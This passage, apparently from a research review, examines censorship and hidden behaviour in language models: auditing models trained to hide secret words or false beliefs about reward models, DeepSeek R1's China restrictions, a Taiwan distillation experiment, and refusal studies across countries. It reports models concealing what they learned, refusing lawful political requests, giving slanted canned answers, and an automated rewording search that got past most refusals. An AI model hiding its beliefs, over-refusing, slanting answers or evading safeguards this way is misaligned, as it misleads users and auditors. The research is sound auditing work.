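Δ(v) = z′(v) − z(v)

where z′ and z are the scores that the fine-tuned and original models give v as the next token. They note which tokens rose most at each position, then count how often each token makes that list.

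For a "smile" model, "photographers" and "selfies" were each on the list at about 52% of positions, "emojis" at 43% and "photos" at 33%. "Smile" itself was not among the 20 most frequent tokens, presumably because training had suppressed it. The method therefore found words related to the secret, but someone reading that list might well have guessed "camera". About half of the 20 tokens began with a dash, which probably reflects the punctuation of the machine-written hints, so it seems a trace can record the style of the training data as well as its subject.

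This method works better than the activation method with mixed data. Kocher and colleagues tried it on models that had learned false facts about cake baking, with up to two ordinary texts mixed in for every training document. At every ratio it found more relevant tokens, and an agent using those tokens scored higher.

They also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models score a model's output during training. In one pass over ordinary text, they found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate. With multilingual text, they found colour words, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish. An auditor who ran only English text could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on another language.

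### Forbidding words without training

A developer can also forbid words without changing the weights. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo. Each card gives a target word to describe and several related words that the description must not use. With no ban in place, only 34.0% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions avoided all the related words.

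Instructions in the prompt raised compliance to 91.2%. Preventing the model from selecting forbidden tokens gave 98.5% when the researchers fixed the list in advance and 96.4% when they checked each word as the model wrote it. Pushing the activations away from features associated with the forbidden words gave only 55.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the prompt instructions 97.4% of the time when it could reason first and 72.2% when it could not.

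Token blocking stops the listed words almost completely, but it works by matching their spelling. A fixed list can block a harmless word that shares a stem with a forbidden one, and synonyms get through. Blocking therefore restricts the underlying concept very little, which the game requires because the description still has to convey the idea.

The method of banning words also affected how informative the descriptions were. When Gemma judged its own descriptions, its ten most likely guesses included the target for 11.3% of those written under the prompt, 17.0% with word-by-word blocking, and 21.1% with altered activations. Candussio and colleagues suggest that altering activations leaves the model's associations intact, whereas blocking tokens has a drawback. A simpler explanation is that over 40% of the descriptions written with altered activations broke the rules, and using forbidden words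 makes the target easier to guess.

The "gold" model's translations show that developers have less control over exactly what is banned when they train a ban into the weights than when they block a list of tokens.

### From one word to a whole topic

A restricted topic differs from a secret word in ways that make it harder to study in some respects and easier in others.

The Taboo model needs its word for nearly everything it was trained to do, but a model can refuse to discuss rivers without recalling any facts about them. The refusing model is more like a Taboo model that has been told to reveal its word. In that case, an auditor using activation readings guessed the word correctly at most 4% of the time. Finding nothing in a refusing model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

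Indirect methods may extract an answer more easily when a model is trained to avoid a topic rather than a word. "Gold" was hard to extract largely because a single token was suppressed, and a topic has no single token to suppress. Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to act on the user's gender while denying that they knew it. When the researchers supplied the opening of the reply, the auditor identified the gender 95% of the time, compared with about 50% from the exchange alone. Vasisht and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to refuse questions about ordinary concepts, and those refusals were similarly fragile.

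Comparing a model with its original can show the subject of the training, but recovering the content is much harder. The agent that named the broad subject for 91% of models scored at least 4 out of 5 in only 30% of cases. For the false-fact models, that score required specific facts. Broader traits are also harder to describe. On three models trained on harmful advice, the plain-English descriptions of Blasi Núñez and colleagues mentioned the subject only in passing, and the agent using them averaged 2.67 out of 5.

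The most serious objection, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that models trained on one narrow thing are unrealistically easy to read. They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, and a partial trace of training on a moderately broad domain. A developer who adds a few thousand political refusals to a large and varied training set would probably leave a trace closer to that of chat training. Kocher and colleagues weaken the objection, since their method still worked with diluted data and on a model trained to hide what it had learned. But researchers built those models too. Casademunt and colleagues avoid the problem by studying Chinese models whose restrictions were not added by researchers.

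The comparison also requires the right earlier version of the model. Minder and colleagues found that, for ten models taught false facts, the version with only pretraining worked as well as the chat version, even though the difference then included all of the chat training. The narrow training came last in those models, and a restriction taught alongside the rest of the training might not stand out in the same way.

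## DeepSeek R1 and the Taiwan experiment

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Outsiders don't have the version from just before its political restrictions were added, so Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with other companies' models. They also trained a small model to restrict what it says about Taiwan, which let them compare the same model before and after training.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. On political subjects, it usually leaves the reasoning out.

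### Refusals that only R1 makes

Naseh and colleagues use the term global censorship for refusals that nearly all models share, such as refusing to help with bombs or hacking. They use local censorship for a restriction found in one model but not in the comparison models. Refusing to help hack a Chinese ministry would count as global censorship, because other models refuse too.

Mixing political prompts with harmful requests would have ruined the measurement. The one existing collection of China-related prompts that the researchers found had 1,156 entries, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so R1's refusals on that collection would be weak evidence of political censorship.

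They therefore built their own. China Digital Times is a bilingual news organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and the researchers used 1,965 of those articles, along with other material on its site, to draw up 96 categories of sensitive subject. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions about these subjects. To find questions that real people had asked, they searched about 85 million Twitter posts and about 85 million Reddit posts for clearly worded English questions about China that contained a sensitive keyword.

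A first filter then removed any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe, and a second kept only the questions that R1 censored. About 10,030 remained, nine-tenths of them from Reddit and Twitter.

The second filter kept only questions that R1 censored, so this set can't be used to measure how often R1 censors political questions. The machine-written questions do allow a rough estimate. About 1,030 of the 1,164 passed both filters, so R1 must have censored at least 88% of them.

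"Global" also covers less than the word suggests, because all three models in the first filter come from American companies. A restriction that American developers share would count as global. If the pool included enough Chinese models, refusing to discuss Tiananmen would also count as global.

### What R1 does in place of answering

Of R1's censored replies, 97.3% were canned answers that were positive about China, and the rest were refusals. In one canned answer, to a question about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 gave a paragraph on the One-China principle and the certainty of reunification, with nothing about the movement. Refusals were most common on the machine-written questions (7.8%) and least common on those from Twitter (1.0%).

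Both forms leave out the reasoning. R1 opens the part of its reply meant for working and closes it again with nothing inside.

A second test measures coverage better, because the researchers didn't choose its questions by looking at R1's replies. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories, and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign of 1958 to 1962. The average over all categories is roughly 95% or more. Thirty questions is a small sample for one category, but chance can't explain 66 perfect scores. A category with a true rate of 90% would reach 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

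The restriction seems to apply only when R1 is asked directly about a sensitive subject. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate the 1,965 deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no sign of censorship. They had GPT-4o translate the articles into English first, though, and R1 might treat the Chinese originals differently.

DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, is much less restricted. It gave set answers to 12.9% of the 10,030 questions and refused 0.5%. R1's rate is far higher even on unselected questions, which suggests that DeepSeek added most of the restriction while training R1 itself.

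Empty reasoning is a useful sign of censorship, but an auditor who searched only for it would miss two other kinds of suppression in R1. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive prompts in Chinese through DeepSeek's own web service. Sensitive material sometimes appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In other cases the service returned only an error message, which suggests a separate filter.

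### Comparing languages

Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate all 10,030 questions into three other languages. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The paper also lists 100% for English, but that figure is a consequence of the filter.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that R1 censors 80% of questions in English and 80% in Korean, and that whether it censors a question in one language is unrelated to whether it censors it in the other. Of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps the 800 that R1 censors in English. The censorship rate on those 800 is 100% in English and 80% in Korean, although the restriction is equally strong in both languages. In practice, a question that is sensitive in one language is probably sensitive in the other, so the false gap would be smaller, but it wouldn't vanish. Because R1's replies vary from run to run, even a second run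 in English would probably censor fewer than all 800.

The filter discards every question that R1 answers in English and censors in Chinese, so this set also cannot show whether R1 has restrictions that work only in Chinese.

The three translated languages are easier to compare with one another, because R1's replies in those languages played no part in the selection. The 38-point gap between Chinese and Farsi is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of it may come from poor translations or from the judge, whose scoring guide was written for English questions and answers. The fairest figure for English is the roughly 95% from the balanced test. That would put Farsi, and probably Korean, below English, though the questions were different. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training may have given some languages more weight than others. Language also affects the form of a restriction.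 Liu and colleagues saw a shift towards deflection in newer Chinese models, which deflected in 2% of political replies in English and 23% in Chinese.

### Finding topics that nobody listed

All of these tests start with a list of sensitive subjects that somebody wrote, so the list leaves out any restriction nobody thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that gets the list from the model instead.

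The crawler starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic". It prompts the model to name subjects it should avoid, partly by supplying the first words of the reply, and discards repeats. To test each new subject, the model writes six requests for help with it and tries to answer them. The subject counts as forbidden if at least half of the attempts fail. Forbidden subjects become starting points for further rounds. Finally, another model groups the results into topics.

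The separate test is essential because a model pushed to list forbidden subjects will produce a list even if it has none. A subject's appearance on the list is therefore only weak evidence that it is forbidden.

Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu 3 8B, whose developers published its safety training data. That data trains the model to decline 36 kinds of request. The crawler found 30 of them by the paper's category counts (31 in its summary), and those it missed were mostly mild, such as requests to describe a dream. Simply asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28, so the crawler hardly helps on a model that readily describes its own rules.

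It helped much more with a distilled version of R1. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. DeepSeek released six students of R1, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Asking this student directly for its forbidden subjects didn't bring up the political ones, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, Xinjiang, protests, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Chinese political system. Some topics were as broad as anything that might harm China's image.

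Without DeepSeek's training, Llama 3.3 70B refused none of these political topics. Both models refused the usual dangerous requests. This is fairly good evidence that the political refusals came from the distillation.

Rager and colleagues also examined how closely empty reasoning tracks refusal in 300 of the student's replies, half of them refusals. Of the refusals, 96% had empty reasoning, or about 144. But only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals, so about 96 of the 150 other replies had empty reasoning too. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that followed the official Chinese position.

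Skipping the reasoning doesn't by itself cause a refusal. When the researchers forced the student to skip it on 100 harmless questions, such as how to grow tomatoes, the student refused only three. (One was about types of tea.)

### Why tests of the same distilled models disagree

Naseh and colleagues asked all six students their 10,030 questions and found almost no censorship. The rate was at most 0.30%, and it was 0.15% for the 70B model that refused whole categories in the crawler test. A third study, *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025), sharpens the conflict. It tested three of the other students on 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese authorities.

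| Student of R1 | Censored, of the 10,030 questions | Refused, of the 1,455 prompts | Skipped reasoning, of the 1,455 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

The refusal rates are roughly a hundred times higher than the censorship rates, for the same models.

The crawler result is the easier one to reconcile. The crawler searches for refusals and counts subjects rather than measuring a refusal rate, so even a model that seldom refuses could end up with a long list. Language also matters, because many of the subjects it found were in Chinese and were tested with Chinese requests, whereas the 10,030 questions were all in English.

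In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), the 7B student refused none of 32 sensitive prompts in English and 2 of 16 in Chinese. These samples are tiny, but the study also shows that the results depend even more on what counts as censorship. Human reviewers coded 78% of the student's Chinese replies as propaganda and none as accurate. The judge used by Naseh and colleagues counted only explicit refusals and slogan-like replies that didn't answer the question. Its guide did not class partial or factually wrong answers as censored, so a detailed reply with a strong official slant could pass.

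Criteria can't explain the table, however. Cyberey and Evans counted refusal phrases, and the other study's judge would have counted those too.

The prompts may explain some of the gap. Most of their prompts seem to come from the public collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected as full of harmful requests. But harmfulness isn't the main reason, because the three student models refused only 7%, 23% and 26% of plainly harmful prompts, in each case a smaller share than of the political ones. The remaining prompts came from a set chosen because an earlier Qwen model had refused them, and the students are built on Qwen models, which would push the refusal rate up somewhat.

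The most likely cause is a difference in formatting. DeepSeek warns that R1-series models tend to skip their reasoning on some queries, and recommends setting them up so that every reply begins with it. Cyberey and Evans left the students free to skip it, and nearly all the refusals came in replies without reasoning. The 32B model refused 43.6% of all prompts, and refusals without reasoning accounted for 41.6% of all prompts. Among Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, at most 0.07% drew a censored reply with empty reasoning. The recommended set-up would explain this difference if it made their students reason. Naseh and colleagues did follow DeepSeek's advice on the randomness setting. But this explanation is an inference, and testing it would require giving the same student the same prompts with and without the recommended set-up.

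The 0.30% figure is therefore poor evidence that R1's students are free of its restrictions, because it applies only to English questions, under one set-up and a narrow definition of censorship.

Counting only refusals also understates the effect. These students answered between 33% and 44% of the political prompts without reasoning first, and those answers often followed the government's line. Cyberey and Evans noticed that refusals tended to concern historical events and criticism of leaders, while prompts that challenged China's sovereignty more often got an answer without reasoning.

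The student models had not lost the knowledge. When Cyberey and Evans altered the 7B model's activations to discourage it from skipping its reasoning, it explained why the Tiananmen events are taboo in China. On Taiwan, as they increased the strength of the change, the model's answers moved from the One-China principle to acknowledging that the matter is complex, and then to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. Removing a restriction can uncover facts about a documented event, but on a contested claim the same method can produce the opposite one-sided answer, depending on how strong the intervention is.

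### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Doubts about the models distilled from R1 remain partly because outsiders can't see DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, and no outsider can count how many were censored. Naseh and colleagues avoided this problem by distilling a model themselves.

They trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 existing reasoning samples plus between 1 and 30 of R1's set answers to questions about Taiwan, all with empty reasoning. After five passes through the data, they tested each model on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

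With 30 added examples, under 3% of the data, the model censored 191 of the 200 replies (95.5%). Ten examples, about 1%, were nearly enough, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing them:

| Ten added examples | Censored replies on Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Picked at random | 82.0% |
| Picked to cover ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| Questions with a fixed refusal as the reply | 98.5% |

The first two versions differ by five replies out of 200, so there is no good evidence that covering more subtopics helped. The fixed refusal made a clear difference. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a single repeated sentence is easier to memorise, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that a repeated opening makes refusals spread to harmless questions. The higher coverage might therefore come with more refusals of harmless questions, but only the Taiwan rates are available for these three versions.

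The main experiment found that training on Taiwan examples also affected answers on other subjects. On 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, censorship rose as the researchers added more Taiwan examples, though it stayed below the rate for Taiwan itself. On ordinary questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the models increasingly answered without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but the examples had taught the models to skip the reasoning as well as how to talk about Taiwan, a habit that wasn't specific to that subject.

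Standard benchmarks would have shown almost none of this. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH 500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| Distilled, no Taiwan examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| With 1 example | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
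| With 10 examples | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| With 30 examples | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues describe performance as largely unaffected, and for the first two benchmarks that seems right. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the changes in that score aren't meaningful. On MATH 500, however, all six models trained with Taiwan examples scored between 80.0% and 82.8%, below the 84.6% of the model trained without any. The drop didn't grow with the number of examples, and it may only reflect a lucky score for the one comparison model. Repeated training runs would show whether the drop is real.

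A larger doubt is that the ten examples may have extended an existing tendency into English, which should be easier than teaching a new one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has political restrictions of its own. Frank found that Qwen2.5-7B refused only 6% of sensitive prompts in English, but human reviewers coded 94% of its Chinese replies as propaganda. The 70B student shows that distillation can add political refusals to a model that originally had none, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many examples that took. Repeating the Taiwan experiment on a Llama model would show whether ten are enough for that model.

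### What other students inherited

Other developers also train models on DeepSeek's outputs, and the results vary. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) looked at Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained on R1's outputs. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese or English, the model mentioned differing views and then switched to the official Chinese position. This finding comes from one model, and the report did not compare its answers with those of the model Bespoke Labs started from.

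CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, did make that comparison and found that the student didn't inherit the teacher's censorship. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company trained a student for financial reasoning on the outputs of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash. It then used 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention China, to separate a restriction on Chinese subjects from general caution about politics. The teacher refused or whitewashed sensitive questions about China. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that the student still behaved like GPT-OSS, the American model it was built from.

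CTGT tested whether a student model can pick up a teacher's political habits from non-political material, and in this one pairing it did not. The Taiwan experiment put censored replies directly into the training data, and ten of them changed most of the model's answers about Taiwan. The two results are compatible if students learn the restriction mainly from censored replies. If so, a company that distils a Chinese model could avoid most of the problem by finding and removing those replies from its training data, including any stock answers that a search for refusals would miss.

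## Where political restrictions begin and end

A question about a protest in Beijing mentions China, involves a crowd and may criticise the government, and any of these could make a model refuse. Liu and colleagues varied the three separately to find out which cause refusals.

### Same request, different country

The ten models tested were four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

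In every request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. One version asks for help organising a sit-in in Hangzhou and Tianjin against the Chinese government's data-collection programme. Other versions move the sit-in to Brussels and Antwerp or to a fictional place, turn it into a show of support, or replace it with an essay the user will write alone. The 216 political requests cover every combination of 18 policies, three settings, two political directions and two kinds of activity (organising others or voicing an opinion).

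| Requests in English | Chinese models refuse | American models refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in another country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others (all settings) | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Voicing an opinion (all settings) | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing a request's setting to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The models treated foreign cities and fictional ones about equally, so naming a real place can't explain the difference.

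American models also refuse some requests involving China. Judging from the percentages, nearly all of their refusals concerned organising people there, and they refused about 45% of such requests. The reason may be user safety, since organising a protest is riskier in China than in Belgium, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Organising and opinion

Among the Chinese models, both the activity and its political direction affected refusals:

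| Chinese models, English requests | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused over half of the requests to organise peaceful support for a government, a higher share than for plain criticism. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 points and opposition raised it by 15.

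Liu and colleagues explain this with research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to gather. A government can learn from complaints where its officials are failing. But when people see a public gathering, they learn how many others are willing to turn out, which makes the next one easier to organise, whatever the first was for. A developer following the same priorities would restrict rallies on both sides.

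Organising raised the American models' refusals by about 7 points when it supported the government and 22 points when it opposed the government. For the Chinese models the increases were 30 and 24 points, so their caution about organising doesn't depend on whether it opposes the government.

The effect of organising differs a lot among the four Chinese models, however. It raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered them by 2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused 90% of all requests set in China, which left little room for an increase.

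Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models refuse requests about organising even when they aren't political. They added 12 non-political requests, such as one for help with a charity book drive. Organising raised refusals of these by 8 points, which is only two replies out of 24. In political requests, it raised refusals by a further 19 points. But when the analysis treats the four models as the sample, chance alone would produce an extra effect that large about 26% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence about Chinese models in general than about these four.

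The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for criticism that didn't involve organising, although the theory predicts that they should answer most of them. One possible reason is that the models can't distinguish criticism from calls to organise. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the opinion requests as not mobilising anyone, while Doubao mostly refused to classify requests about organising in China. At least three of the models can therefore make the distinction, but their refusals don't follow it.

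Liu and colleagues leave three explanations open. Developers may restrict too much because letting a forbidden answer through harms them more than refusing a harmless request. Refusals learned in safety training on related subjects may have spread, or the models may have absorbed the pattern from their training text. Spreading seems plausible because requests to support a policy and requests to oppose it differ by little more than one word, and Kim and Kim found that refusals depend on wording. Spreading would also explain why the models refused nearly a quarter of requests to voice support.

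### What changes in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, though their coding of those replies is still preliminary. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. The gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 18.

In Chinese, part of the gap took the form of deflections rather than refusals. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese replies, while the English replies were mostly clear refusals or clear help. The researchers used the term more broadly than usual. They counted replies that only sent the user to official channels as refusals, so the deflections were mainly replies that gave some help but hedged or withheld the rest. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the gap rose to 32 points, so deflections account for about a third of the narrowing. An audit in English would overestimate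 how often these models openly refuse Chinese users.

Frequent refusal doesn't make a restriction durable either. In a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election, an automated search for new wordings got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' English refusals. The average for American models was 40.7%, but individual models ranged from 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.4% for GPT-4o. These results are also preliminary.

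### What Chinese rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, or *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.

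A peaceful rally in favour of a pension reform doesn't obviously fall under any of these, but "social stability" is vague enough that a cautious company might include the rally.

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public, so they don't require any restriction in a copy of a model that someone runs in Berlin. But if a company trains one model for both China and other markets, users abroad may get the restrictions too.

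Technical standards give more detailed guidance. An earlier standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. The current national standard sets the tests for whether models refuse forbidden questions and answer legitimate ones. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translation of the current standard, says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

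The experiment shows that these models are sensitive to political activity in China, but it can't show that regulation is the cause, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their training data, methods and commercial choices. The direct comparison between the two groups was also weak. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models' refusal rates exceeded American models' by more on political requests than on other harmful requests. They estimated a difference of 18 points, but randomly assigning the eight models to two groups would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

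Censored training text is another possible cause. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on what remains after censorship may be less likely to reflect forbidden views, even if nobody trains it to avoid them. This could easily explain slanted answers, but it seems less likely to explain explicit refusals, which a model would normally learn from examples of refusing.

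### Telling censorship from safety

A model may refuse a political prompt for ordinary safety reasons rather than because the subject is political. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tries to separate the two kinds of refusal by removing the political content from 3,600 prompts. Half of the prompts came from tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The researchers adapted the other half from prompts sensitive in China to fit six countries, including the United States, France and Israel.

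In the first method, GPT-4o extracts the topics of a prompt and puts them into a neutral question, which asks whether the model can answer questions about those topics. Since the question asks for nothing harmful, the study counts a refusal as censorship. It then calculates

S = 1 − R_c / R_r

where R_r is the refusal rate on the original prompts and R_c the rate on the neutral ones. If a model refuses 40% of the originals and 10% of the neutral questions, S is 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of its refusals have disappeared. The second method leaves the prompt alone and erases political information from the model's internal representation of it.

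Most of the seven models showed some censorship by this standard. Only two came from Chinese companies, so the finding isn't limited to them.

The neutral question is a weak test. A model can agree to answer questions about Tiananmen and then recite a set statement, as R1 does, and the study deliberately excludes such softer forms of censorship. The rewriting also removes both the harmful and the political content of a prompt, so a drop in refusals doesn't show which of the two had caused them. The experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the two better, because it changes the country but keeps the activity the same.

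### Why the 2026 comparisons disagree

Ozerov (2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China for the testing company Vals AI. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's latest rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. Some openly criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered that China violates human rights and listed the kinds of evidence.

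This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.8 Max refused 71% of requests set in China. Both studies tested that model, but Ozerov mostly asked questions, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. A model could well give the official view of protests when asked about them and still refuse to help organise one.

The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of the models' answers were balanced. Otherwise, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

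These results are hard to compare because the studies score the same reply differently. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 to +1. A reply counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, presents the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of values. Mixed answers score 0, and refusals can be scored as 0 or +1, or left out.

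In an invented example, a model gives 100 replies, of which 30 criticise China, 20 endorse the official position, 20 are mixed and 30 are refusals.

| Way of scoring | Result for the same 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Pro-China scale, refusals count as 0 | −0.10 |
| Pro-China scale, refusals count as +1 | +0.20 |
| Pro-China scale, refusals left out | −0.14 |
| Share balanced, if only mixed answers qualify | 20% |
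| Share balanced, if critical answers also qualify | 50% |
| Refusal rate | 30% |

The model could therefore appear slightly critical of China, slightly favourable to it, or mostly unbalanced. An average near zero is especially ambiguous, because it could come from a model that always describes both sides or from one that gives propaganda half the time and criticism the other half. Reporting the share of balanced answers would distinguish these two models.

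Both kinds of score also mix contested claims with suppressed facts. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 on research into Alibaba's Qwen, which did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Qwen failed to report a documented event, so balance is the wrong standard for judging its response. On Ozerov's scale, such a denial and an endorsement of China's claim to Taiwan would both count as pro-China.

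In another October measurement, Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, and a judge model marked 98 of the answers (87%) as censored, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net. Interpretic AI publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed, so it has an interest in a high figure. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

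### Language, setting and subject

Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers about China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Naseh and colleagues translated their questions into three languages and found that R1's censorship was also strongest in Chinese of the three.

An auditor can't assume that a model's English answer will always be the freer one. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that when the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security, the English answer followed official priorities more closely than the Chinese and Danish ones. This is only one question, so it can't overturn the general pattern of freer answers in English.

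The test setting also affects the results, so a score from one setting is a poor guide to another. Telling models that they were running inside an American company generally made them less favourable to China. The models may use a question's language as a clue to what the user expects, and a stated location would give them a similar clue. Chinese models also usually became less favourable, and refused less, when Ozerov ran them in software for coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed results substantially, and more models then reasoned about what the testers wanted.

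Studies also disagree about whether the country in a question matters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* concludes that the topic, not the country, triggers the restriction. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in countries other than China. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes they stopped discussing the country they had been asked about. Substantial official framing appeared in 24% of answers in English and 59% of answers in Mandarin.

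Both findings could be right, because CEIAS looked for official messages in the answers, while Liu and colleagues counted refusals. A model might refuse mainly when a request concerns China, but repeat official Chinese positions whenever a topic resembles one that is sensitive in China. Liu and colleagues would count a reply about Belgium as help if it did part of the task, even if it also contained a passage on Chinese sovereignty.

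Political effects can also appear in ordinary work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, insert official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China into routine tasks. The anoni.net report describes tests by the company Hirundo, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote the same web service for different clients. Hirundo reported that attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. But it had picked this task from eleven because it showed the clearest gap, and it could not tell whether the gap was deliberate. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model.

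### Answers that vanish from the screen

The answers users see on a web service may come from a filter as well as the model. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, in Spanish and Chinese, on the night of 17 November. One of the Spanish questions to DeepSeek was whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts.

DeepSeek's visible reasoning included the aim of giving factual and balanced information. After the service had found 29 search results and opened five pages, DeepSeek began to summarise reports of closed accounts. It also correctly identified "extreme feminism" as a target of the Chinese internet regulator's clean-up campaigns. The whole text was then replaced by a single line stating that the question was beyond DeepSeek's scope.

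Text disappeared from the screen twice during the test. A language model can't remove text it has already sent, so a separate part of the service must have removed it, most likely a filter that checked the text as it appeared. Two cases are evidence that such a filter exists, but they are too few to show how often it acts. The facts also came from a web search, so the test provides little evidence about what DeepSeek has stored in its weights.

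A tester who saved only the final screen would have recorded a refusal by the model. Liu and colleagues' results have the same problem, because they counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals. Some of the behaviour they measured may therefore be missing from a downloaded copy of the model.

### Models from other countries

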